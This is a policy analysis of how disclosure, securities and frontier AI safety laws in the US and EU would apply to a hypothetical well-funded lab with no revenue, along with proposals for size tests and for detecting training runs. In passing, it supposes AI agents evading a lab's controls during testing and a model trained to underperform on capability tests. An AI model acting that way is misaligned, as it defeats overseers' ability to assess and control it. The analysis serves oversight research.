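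For frontier AI, the two groups may need very different things. A filing has to cover what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. When an event may never happen, US courts judge whether it is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. But an investor in one company measures magnitude by the event's effect on that company.

Suppose the example lab is worth $8 billion and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. Shareholders can lose only their $8 billion, because limited liability protects the rest of their wealth, so their expected loss is $8 million a year, or 0.1% of the company's value. Someone buying shares in a lab whose research may well fail anyway could reasonably ignore a loss that small. An investor might even welcome a test result showing the model was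 dangerously capable, since the lab hopes to sell that capability one day.

Investors who own shares in many companies would lose much more in such a disaster, so a test that considered their whole portfolios would capture more of the harm. Georgiev (2026), a law professor commenting on an SEC proposal, notes that the existing rules do not take this approach.

The example lab's filing would probably still mention catastrophic risk, as Anthropic's S-1 did, because companies list remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits. But the law would not reliably make it publish a worrying test result that posed little threat to the company's value.

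The SEC may soon require even less. Under its May 2026 proposal, a company would have to make full disclosures only if it had a public float (the value of shares not held by affiliates) of at least $2 billion in two successive years and had been reporting for at least 60 months, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026). The current waiting period is 12 months, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*. Companies that missed either threshold would fall into a lighter tier and could leave risk factors out of their periodic reports. Georgiev points out that this tier would include GE Vernova, an energy company with a public float of $144 billion, because it has not been reporting for long enough. A lab that began reporting in 2027 could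 stay in the lighter tier until 2032, however valuable it became.

### The AI Disclosures Project's proposal

Strauss and colleagues, who run the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, want to add AI disclosures to the forms that reporting companies already file. They base this proposal on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires a company to report a cyber incident on Form 8-K, a notice of important events, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The company must also describe in its annual report, Form 10-K, how it manages cyber risk.

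The project would create an equivalent 8-K item for AI incidents. The annual report would gain a section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests and monitors its systems, and which suppliers it depends on. SEC guidance would explain which AI events are material.

To show that current filings fall short, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. They used a small language model to classify the tone of those they could read, and it rated 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Most of the filings concerned business deals and financial news, and few dealt with safety. The classification is rough, and a mostly positive tone does not prove that companies hid incidents, but it suggests that companies mainly use the form for good news when they are free to choose what to report.

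Under the proposal, outsiders would learn a good deal about the example lab's business. They could read its audited accounts, see how much it spent on computing and find out who was responsible for overseeing its AI. The lab would probably also have to report theft of the model's weights under the existing cyber item, since the model may be the lab's most valuable asset.

The incident item would reveal less. Under the proposal, a company reports an AI failure that has a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, compliance or financial results. The examples include mispriced loans, service outages and errors that require compensating customers. The example lab has no customers, service or revenue. If its agents broke into another company's servers, the legal consequences might well make the incident material. If they evaded the lab's controls during a test and caused no lasting damage,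 the lab could reasonably conclude it had nothing to file.

*AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) argues that the story of a runaway superintelligence does not belong in corporate filings. It attributes the risks that matter to competition and the pursuit of profit, and prefers a test based on business effects to one based on a model's capabilities. This approach may suit a company selling chatbots to millions of people, but Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has set out to build superintelligence before it sells anything.

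Moini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, also supports new size triggers for frontier AI companies but calls securities law the wrong tool for regulating safety. Moini's main argument for the triggers is that much of the economy now depends on these companies' models, and Moini's examples include a roughly 12-hour OpenAI outage in June 2025. That argument does not apply to the example lab, because nobody outside the lab depends on its model.

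### Choosing a route

Securities reporting is ready to use because the forms exist, auditors know how to check the accounts, and the SEC can punish false statements. A size trigger would also reach large private companies outside AI, which many reformers want for other reasons. But a trigger based on value or money raised would probably need an act of Congress. One such bill, the *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act*, got no further than a committee hearing in December 2022 (LegiScan, 2022), even though Reed (2022) told the Senate that large companies were "exploiting weaknesses in our securities laws to stay or go dark". A similar bill has better prospects now that Democrats have won both chambers in November 2026 (*Senate Banking Democrats Urge SEC Chair Atkins to Withdraw Regulation Crypto Assets*, 2026), but the president would still have to sign it, and an SEC that is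 now reducing disclosure would have to carry it out.

Companies can also avoid securities duties by changing where their shares trade or who owns them. In 1999, a new rule required companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, a US market for unlisted shares, to file reports with the SEC. Brian Bushee and Leuz, whose study Langevoort and Thompson describe, found that 76% of the companies not already filing left the market instead. A frontier lab could similarly choose its investors to stay below a reporting threshold. A duty that begins when the lab trains a frontier model would be much harder to avoid, because training such models is its core business.

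A separate safety duty can also require labs to report test results, internal use and incidents, whether or not they matter to shareholders. States can impose one without waiting for Congress, as California and New York have done. But legislators then have to settle matters that securities law settled long ago, including who checks the reports and what happens when a lab lies. A safety report alone would also leave outsiders uninformed about the lab's finances, which affect how fast it can build larger models and whether it meets a size threshold based on spending.

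The safety duty matters more for the example lab, since even the securities reforms that reach it would reveal little about its model. But a safety law could require some of the same information as securities reporting without using the same triggers. It could require every frontier developer to file a short audited statement each year of the money it has raised, its spending on AI and computing, and its main owners. The example lab's statement would show the $1.5 billion it had spent on AI, and a regulator could use that figure to apply a size test.

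The statement would not have to be public immediately. Haresh Sapra, another Chicago professor, told Chicago Booth Review that private companies could share more information with investors and regulators without making it public. Zingales prefers publication, because a regulator may grow too close to the companies it oversees if no one else sees the information, but suggests delaying sensitive figures by up to two years. That delay might be acceptable for a lab's accounts, but it would be far too long for a report of a dangerous incident.

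## Defining which labs are covered, and from when

Anyone drafting a separate safety duty has to decide how large a lab must be before the heavier obligations apply, and which event starts each obligation. These tests are separate because a lab can have billions of dollars for years without releasing anything, and a lab that the law still counts as small can release a model.

The example lab has $8 billion but no revenue and no release, so current US laws leave out most of what it might disclose, on grounds of both size and timing. The size test matters more, because if a duty applies only to large developers, starting it earlier would not cover a lab that the law does not count as large.

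### Where the laws stand

The US state laws share a template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to adopt a comprehensive frontier AI law, after California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California's SB 53 already applies. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act both take effect on 1 January 2027, although many of the Illinois duties start a year later.

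Connecticut is not among the three, but its SB 5 created one AI disclosure duty. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), employers that give notice of a mass layoff must tell the state whether it is related to their use of AI. A lab of 50 people that is still hiring would have nothing to report under this duty.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers can choose to sign a Code of Practice that details how to comply.

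The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill. It came from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In late August it was still waiting for a committee to amend and vote on it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to do so in September and to add language prompted by the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

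### How each law measures size

All three state laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same revenue figure.

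Revenue has advantages as a test. Companies already calculate it, tax authorities can check it, and using it spares young companies with little money for compliance staff. The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But a lab with no revenue can still be well funded and close to the frontier, as the example lab is.

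The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two size tiers. A large frontier developer must have had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A very large one must have had both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The example lab's $1.5 billion of spending exceeds the lower tier's minimum, but with no revenue the lab would stay outside both tiers however much it spent.

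The bill is still an improvement on the June draft. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, that draft included the $50 million revenue requirement in its definition of a frontier developer. Under that definition, the example lab would have owed nothing, not even incident reports. The July bill moved the requirement to the large tier.

The officials who would run the federal system could not close the remaining gap. The bill lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them. It requires the Under Secretary to choose levels that capture the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware. But greater efficiency is mostly a reason to lower a computing threshold, because it lets a developer build an equally capable model with fewer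 operations.

California's law has a better mechanism for revision. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. The law says "large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced frontier developers, which plainly describes a lab with $8 billion. The department can only advise, so the Legislature would still have to change the test.

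### Affiliates and borrowed models

All of these size tests include the revenue of a lab's affiliates, which makes them harder to avoid by splitting the lab into several companies. Affiliates are broadly the companies that control the lab, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. If a technology company with $10 billion in revenue bought control of the example lab, the lab would become large under SB 53 even if it still sold nothing. An investor with a minority stake and no control would not have this effect, whatever its revenue. The revenue test therefore tends to cover a lab inside a big company but not an independent lab with the same model.

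The federal bill's definition of an affiliate may contain a mistake. The state laws cover direct and indirect control, but the U.S. House text mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally it excludes a parent that owns the lab directly. A court might well reject that reading, but adding "directly or indirectly" would avoid the argument.

The laws have another gap in how they count computing. SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but does not clearly add up the computing they use. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company then applies another 6 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model, but neither company used more than 10^26 itself, so each could argue that it is not a frontier developer.

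A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's published model could face the opposite problem, because the fine-tuned version is also over the limit if the original training took more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act protect the start-up by counting only the computing "the person has used, or intends to use". The Illinois and federal definitions are less explicit about whose computing counts.

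### Duties that begin with training, internal use or release

Some duties under SB 53 apply to every frontier developer as soon as it becomes one, which can be on the first day of a training run. It must report critical safety incidents, must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must not silence or punish certain staff who raise concerns, though the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

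A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. This duty applies even before the developer releases a model. The framework must cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, and the developer normally sends the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A lab must publish a report on a specific model only when it releases that model, and giving access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count as a release. An outside tester could therefore spend weeks with the example lab's model without triggering the report, and an investor examining it before a funding round probably could too. Illinois adds "researching" to the exempt purposes, which might also cover a long collaboration with a research partner.

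A lab could also earn money from a model without deploying it, for example by using it to trade shares or to design drugs that the lab then sells. If that brought in more than $500 million in a year, the lab would count as large and have to provide the internal-use summaries, without ever having to publish a report on the model.

### Kwon and Casper on internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and a federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal treat models that companies use only internally. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use deserves attention because companies often give these models more access and run them with fewer safeguards. A model used by a lab's own researchers might read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems on the lab's servers, which a public chatbot normally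 cannot do.

The first gap they identify is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a review before a large developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. A model may move gradually from experiments to everyday work, with no particular day when testing ends. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a system leaves the developer's custody.

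The laws also rely on assessments at fixed points, while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company could have classed each change as too small to report. The next quarterly summary would come later and leave out the underlying test data. The EU's Code of Practice requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially, but developers largely decide for themselves whether a change is material.

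Regulators still lack information about models that companies use only internally. A public product generates user complaints, news coverage and outside research, but an internal model generates none of these, so regulators may not even know that a company has a model covered by the law.

Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to define internal use more clearly. A law could base the definition on what a system does, for instance whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or on a threshold for the total computing used to run the model. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, a lab running its model on 10,000 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. Running a model usually uses chips less efficiently than training, so the real time would probably be longer. A computing threshold is easier to check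 than whether a company relies on a system, but a model could do something dangerous on its first day, before it reaches the threshold.

The three gaps they identify do not include the revenue test, although that test exempts the example lab from almost all of SB 53's provisions on internal use. Defining "extensively" would not change that, because only large developers have to carry out the review.

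### Whether the EU Act covers a model that never reaches the market

The EU has no revenue test for developers of general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has extra safety duties. Training the example lab's model took at least ten times that many, so the dispute is over timing.

The Act's statement of its own scope, Article 2(1), refers to placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. For an AI system, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable, it also refers to putting the system into service. Kwon and Casper, drawing on an earlier analysis by Matteo Pistillo, connect the two in three steps:

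1. Article 3(11) says that a developer can put a system into service for its own use.
2. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that if a developer builds its model into such a system, the model should count as placed on the market.
3. Using a model internally nearly always means building it into a system with tools and access to data, so most internal use of these models should be covered.

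Kwon and Casper read the Act's research exemptions narrowly. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that this covers work such as building models to study safety, but should not cover using AI to speed up the development of commercial models. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, so in their view it no longer applies once a lab is using the system.

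The text also supports the opposing case. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That describes the example lab well. Under the EU Court of Justice's case law, a recital can help interpret the law but cannot override its articles.

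But the same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A regulator could rely on that sentence to cover the example lab, and the lab could rely on Article 3(63) to argue that it isn't covered. The lab's reading seems somewhat stronger for a model that does only AI research, because it rests on an article rather than a recital. The lab's case would be much weaker if it used the model to run a service for customers.

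Even if regulators won the argument, they would mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, according to Kwon and Casper, because the detailed report on each model is due only when it goes on the market. A lab with all its staff and computers in California could also say that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

### What the example lab owes under each law

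The RAISE Act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. In the table, the example lab has staff using its model in all three states and in the EU, so that location does not affect the comparison. The table also treats every law as fully in force and the federal bill as enacted.

| Law or bill | Duties now | Duties added on release | Duties that never apply while revenue is zero |
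|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Incident reports, no misleading statements, staff protections | Basic model report | Safety framework, internal-use summaries, published risk assessments |
| RAISE Act | Incident reports, no misleading statements | Basic model report | As SB 53, plus an ownership statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incident reports, no misleading statements, staff protections | Basic model report | As the RAISE Act, plus an audit |
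| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, compliance with any emergency order | Fuller model report | Safety framework, internal-use summaries, audit, ownership statement |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | All duties for models with systemic risk | None, since revenue is irrelevant |

Under all four US texts, the example lab would have to report an incident to the government, but it would not have to tell the public anything as long as it released nothing.

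When a lab releases a model, the three state laws require a basic report giving the lab's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Only large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, so the example lab could legally sell one of the most capable models in the world without including those assessments in its report.

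The FRONTIER Act requires every frontier developer to include its risk assessments in the model report. But this requirement refers to assessments made under the developer's safety framework, which the example lab would not have to write. Without a framework, the lab could argue that it had no assessments to report.

Suppose the lab starts selling access in January 2029 and earns $10 million a month. By the end of June it has earned $60 million. The FRONTIER Act checks a developer's size on the first day of each month, so the lab becomes large on 1 July. It then has 90 days, until the end of September, to publish its framework. Under SB 53, the lab would remain small because it would earn only $120 million that year. Even if it earned $600 million, it would not become large until January 2030, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

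### Other ways to measure size

The California Legislature listed some criteria for the Department of Technology to consider when it reviews the definitions. Ideally, a developer could tell before training whether the law would cover it, the test would be simple, and outsiders could check the result. These criteria are sensible for comparing the alternatives.

| Test | Example lab | How a similar lab could avoid it | Who else it might catch |
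|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^26 operations | Covered | Build an equally capable model with less computing | Small companies, as computing gets cheaper |
| Revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Sell nothing | A university with a large hospital |
| AI spending of $1 billion in 36 months | Covered | Get computing free from an investor | A large company with many routine AI projects |
| $1 billion raised from investors | Covered | Take its money from a parent company | A biotech or car company |
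| Valuation of $1 billion | Covered if investors value it above the money they put in | Delay its next funding round | Any fashionable start-up |
| Dangerous capabilities | Unknown until someone tests the model | Avoid the tests or train the model to do badly on them | A small team with one unusual model |

Training compute does well on California's standards because a lab plans a large training run in advance and knows roughly how many operations it will take. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for this test in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that compute can be measured before training and correlates with capability and cost. They recommended using it as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer attention, because it is too crude to determine what precautions a model needs.

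A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated in two ways. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $140 million now would cost about $24 million after five years, and more small companies would cross the threshold. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability each year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today would need only 2.5 × 10^25 after two years, and would fall below the threshold.

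A test based on the cost of computing only partly solves this. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would count a model as frontier if it took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. As computing prices fall, more models exceed the operations threshold and fewer exceed the cost threshold. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered large developers, defined as companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. That definition would probably have included the example lab, but the March 2026 amendments replaced it with the revenue test.

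Total AI spending is a better measure of a lab's resources than the cost of one training run, because it includes failed experiments, salaries and security. The FRONTIER Act's definition is usefully broad, counting amounts "paid or incurred" however the company accounts for them. But a new lab's 36-month total takes time to build up. At $500 million a year, the lab would need two years to reach the $1 billion threshold. If it trained its first frontier model at the end of its first year, it could use that model internally for another year before the size test applied.

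A test based on money raised can fill this gap, since investors often provide money before the lab spends it. SSI announced its first $1 billion about three months after it launched. Outsiders can also check the amount raised against Form D filings, though the filings have limitations. The test would miss a lab funded entirely by its parent company, but the parent's revenue or spending would probably mean that the lab is covered anyway.

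Valuation is less reliable because investors may negotiate a private company's price only once a year or less, and the company can influence when. SSI's last known valuation was more than a year old when Nvidia invested. A fall in the market could also end a lab's coverage under the law even if its model hadn't changed.

Capability is the criterion closest to what the public cares about, because a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software deserves scrutiny even if it was cheap to train. But someone has to test the model first, and for an internal model that is usually the lab. A capability test therefore works better as an extra power for a regulator that already has some evidence than as the rule a secretive lab uses to decide whether it must report.

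### Regulating the company or the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that regulation should mainly target companies rather than individual models. They think many of the important risks come from how a developer operates as a whole, including how it protects its weights, uses models internally and makes safety decisions. Rules attached to individual models can miss these activities, and lawmakers would have to keep redefining which models are covered as training methods changed. A trigger based on a company's spending on AI research and development would cover its work from training onwards and exempt most start-ups.

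A company-level duty suits the example lab because it would cover the experiments that led to the lab's one model and the AI systems the lab builds with that model, even if the lab never gave any of them a product name.

One objection to a spending threshold is that a company may not need a large budget to build a dangerous model. A small company could copy much of a bigger model's ability by training on its answers, or find a cheaper method that the large labs had missed. A rule based on models could cover that company, but a spending threshold would not. Another objection is that companies can restructure more easily than they can hide a huge training run. A lab might rent its computing through one company, employ its researchers in another and take its money in a third. Ordinary affiliate rules cover companies under common ownership, but they may not cover a friendly investor that owns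 20% and supplies chips at a discount.

The level of the threshold also matters a good deal. The example lab spends an average of $500 million a year, so a trigger of $1 billion a year would exclude it, but a trigger of $1 billion over three years would cover it.

The US laws already combine the two approaches, using a test based on the model to decide who is a frontier developer and a company-wide test to decide which of those developers are large. This excludes a carmaker with large revenues but no frontier model, and it limits what a small developer has to do. The company-wide test only needs a better measure of resources.

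### A clause that covers the example lab

The smallest fix to the FRONTIER Act would be to delete the revenue condition from its definition of a large frontier developer, leaving the $1 billion spending test. Replacing "and" with "or" between the two conditions would also cover the example lab, but it would classify a small company as large once it had trained a frontier model and earned $50 million. A state could add a spending test alongside its $500 million revenue test.

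A new law could cover new labs sooner and close the gaps between affiliates. For example:

1. A frontier developer is a person that, together with its affiliates, has used more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. Computing used by an unrelated developer of an earlier model does not count.
2. A frontier developer is large if, together with its affiliates, it meets any of these tests:
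   - it had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year;
   - it spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months, counting free or discounted computing at its market price;
   - it has raised at least $1 billion from investors since it was founded.
3. The duties of a large frontier developer begin 30 days after it first meets paragraphs 1 and 2, whether or not it has made a model available to anyone else.
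4. A large frontier developer remains large until it has neither trained nor held a frontier model for 12 months.
5. An accredited university is not large because of a model that it trains and uses only for academic research.
6. The regulator may raise or lower any of these numbers after public consultation.

"Affiliate" would have its broad state-law meaning, which includes direct control. The fourth paragraph deals with a lab that stops training and cuts its spending but keeps using its existing model. Starting the duties with training also allows the law to apply without anyone having to decide when testing became internal use, although individual duties might still depend on that.

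| Case | Frontier developer? | Large? | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example lab | Yes, it has one model above 10^26 | Yes, on spending and money raised | All duties, without any release |
| New lab with $2 billion, starting its first large run | Yes, by intention | Yes, on money raised | All duties after 30 days |
| University that trains a 1.2 × 10^26 model for research | Yes | No, because of the exemption | Incident reports, and a basic report on release |
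| Start-up with $60 million that fine-tunes a published model | No, it used little computing itself | No | Nothing |
| Start-up with $300 million that trains its own 1.2 × 10^26 model | Yes | No | Incident reports, and a basic report on release |

The exemption is needed because SB 53 has no academic exemption, and a private university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year. If such a university trained a frontier model, its hospital revenue could make it a large frontier developer, while the example lab was not one. The New York State Senate text, by contrast, fully exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. Under the clause above, a university would still have to report a serious incident, which seems fair to ask of anyone holding such a model. It would lose the exemption if it began using the model for commercial work.

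The start-up with $300 million might have a method efficient enough to build a model as capable as the example lab's, and it would still have only the lighter duties. The regulator could lower the spending and funding thresholds, but it would have to notice the problem first, and companies that had planned around the old figures would object. A power to designate a particular developer on evidence of dangerous capabilities would be quicker. It would also give the regulator more discretion over a small company, so the law would need to specify what evidence is enough and let the company challenge the decision.

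A lab's intentions could also be disputed. It might say that it planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and carried on only because the early results were good. Its budget and chip reservations would be useful evidence, and once it passed 10^26 its plans would no longer matter. At most, it would have delayed coverage until then, perhaps by several weeks or months.

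## Finding a lab that announces nothing

Even if a law defines the example lab as a large frontier developer, the lab may disclose nothing, because the regulator may not know that it has trained a frontier model. The regulator can find out by requiring labs to register or by getting information from the companies that supply and fund the lab.

### Registration by the lab

New York's register opens on 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. *Large frontier developer disclosure*, a section of N.Y. General Business Law, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's business names, main address, New York offices and three contacts. If the company or its ultimate parent is private, the statement also names everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more,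 or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company names only owners of 50% or more, since securities law already makes its larger shareholders public.

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, publishes a list of the developers that have filed and divides its running costs among them.

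The FRONTIER Act has a nearly identical system. Under the U.S. House text, developers file with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and renew their filings every year. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that California's SB 53 has no equivalent.

If the example lab had to file, the public would learn from the published list that it had trained a frontier model, or had begun to, which is more than outsiders know about SSI. The ownership section might reveal much less. If the founders and staff own 40% of the lab and the 30 funds split the rest equally, each fund owns 2% and the statement names none of them. Neither law makes clear whether the public would see the owners' names at all.

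But the example lab does not have to file, because both registers cover only large frontier developers and the lab has no revenue. New York's regulator can consider additional reporting requirements, according to Cooley, but it probably cannot change the size test in the statute. Vivek Mohan, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the regulator would probably enforce the filing and fee rules vigorously. Even so, it has no reason to look for a company that the law exempts.

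A better register would require every frontier developer to file before starting a training run that it expects to pass 10^26 operations. A small start-up could complete the form in a day, and the law could still charge fees only to large developers. A dishonest lab might not file, but the regulator would only have to prove that the lab had trained the model without registering if it later found the model.

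### What a run of 10^26 operations takes

How easily suppliers could spot an unregistered lab depends on how much hardware the lab needs. At the speed and rent assumed earlier for SSI, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours and costs about $140 million. A cluster of 30,000 chips would finish it in about 96 days. The assumed speed, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, is about 40% of the H100's theoretical maximum of 9.89 × 10^14, the figure used in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). Chips in a large run fall short of that maximum largely because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

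Newer hardware shortens the run. By Parshall's figures, eight of Nvidia's later B200 chips match about 18 H100s, so one B200 should perform about 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second. With the H100 renting for $2 an hour, the B200 is cheaper for the same work if it rents for less than 2.25 times that, or $4.50. The rents in the table are illustrative because large customers negotiate their own prices and rarely publish them.

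| Chip | Share of peak speed that is useful | Rent per hour | Chip-hours | Cost | Days on 30,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 40% | $2 | 69 million | $139 million | 96 |
| H100 | 34% | $2 | 83 million | $165 million | 115 |
| H100 | 40% | $3 | 69 million | $208 million | 96 |
| B200 | 40% | $3 | 31 million | $93 million | 43 |
| B200 | 40% | $5 | 31 million | $154 million | 43 |

The 34% figure comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper states that a run of this size needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, but its assumptions give about 38,000.

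The highest cost is a little over twice the lowest, but it is still under 3% of the $8 billion the example lab has raised, so cost would not stop the lab. Spending even the lowest amount would make it a large customer of whoever rented it the chips.

The cluster's 30,000 H100s would also need about 48 megawatts of electricity, as much as 40,000 American homes use. This is based on Parshall's estimate of about 1 kilowatt for each chip and its share of the server, plus 60% for cooling. B200s with the same combined speed would need roughly 30 megawatts. Parshall notes that satellites can readily detect computing facilities above about 10 megawatts, but their images don't show who is renting the machines inside.

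### The 2023 order and what exists now

The US government briefly had a way to ask labs about their training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing the most capable models or intended to. These companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

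The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing frontier AI models. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have to tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

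The proposal had no revenue test, and its definition of a company did not depend on profit, so the example lab would have had to report its run before starting it. The separate test for clusters started at 10^20 operations a second, so it would not have covered the lab's 30,000 H100s, which have a theoretical maximum of about 3 × 10^19. BIS would have kept the answers confidential, so the public would still not have known about the run.

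Another proposed rule, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help in cyberattacks. An American lab renting from an American provider would not have triggered a report.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized either rule. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the cloud rule as proposed.

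The government's current rules on renting out chips are mainly about China. In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop companies getting around chip export controls by using data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre providing significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, roughly a fortieth of the cluster in the estimate. Suppliers and data centres therefore have to find out where some fairly small customers are based, but they don't have to report an American customer using chips in the United States.

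One part of the rule could reveal an American lab. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. The rule exempts shipments to qualifying US-headquartered users, but the exporter has to report them. If the example lab put its own chips in Malaysia, BIS would probably find out, but nobody would have to file this report for the same chips in Texas.

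The White House also reviews new frontier models, but a lab that wants to avoid notice has little reason to take part. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the review was supposed to be voluntary and that the White House had no plans to publish its framework.

### Who could report the lab

Cloud providers are the best placed to find such a lab, because they have to measure each customer's usage to bill for it. Heim and colleagues propose using those records for oversight. A provider can calculate the most computing a customer could have done from which chips it had and for how many hours. In the example, 30,000 H100s could in theory have performed about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 96 days. That is enough to justify asking the lab what it was doing, although the provider cannot tell from the billing records whether the lab trained one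 model or 50.

The provider can narrow the search by looking at power use and traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, communicating in regular patterns with each other and sending little traffic to or from the internet. The provider can look for these signs without reading the customer's code or data, but it can't check what the model was trained on or how it did in safety tests. The regulator can therefore use a provider's report only to identify which lab to question.

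If a lab buys its own chips, there is no cloud provider to report it. *Governing Through the Cloud* mentions a chip registry, in which sellers would record each sale and transfer of advanced chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) allows for a scheme that also covers hardware sellers and companies that run large clusters for themselves. A registry would have to track resales, because chips often pass through server makers and distributors before reaching the company that uses them.

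Building permits and applications for grid connections can reveal a large new data centre long before it opens. They help most when a lab builds its own site, because if the lab rents, they normally list the landlord or the operator instead.

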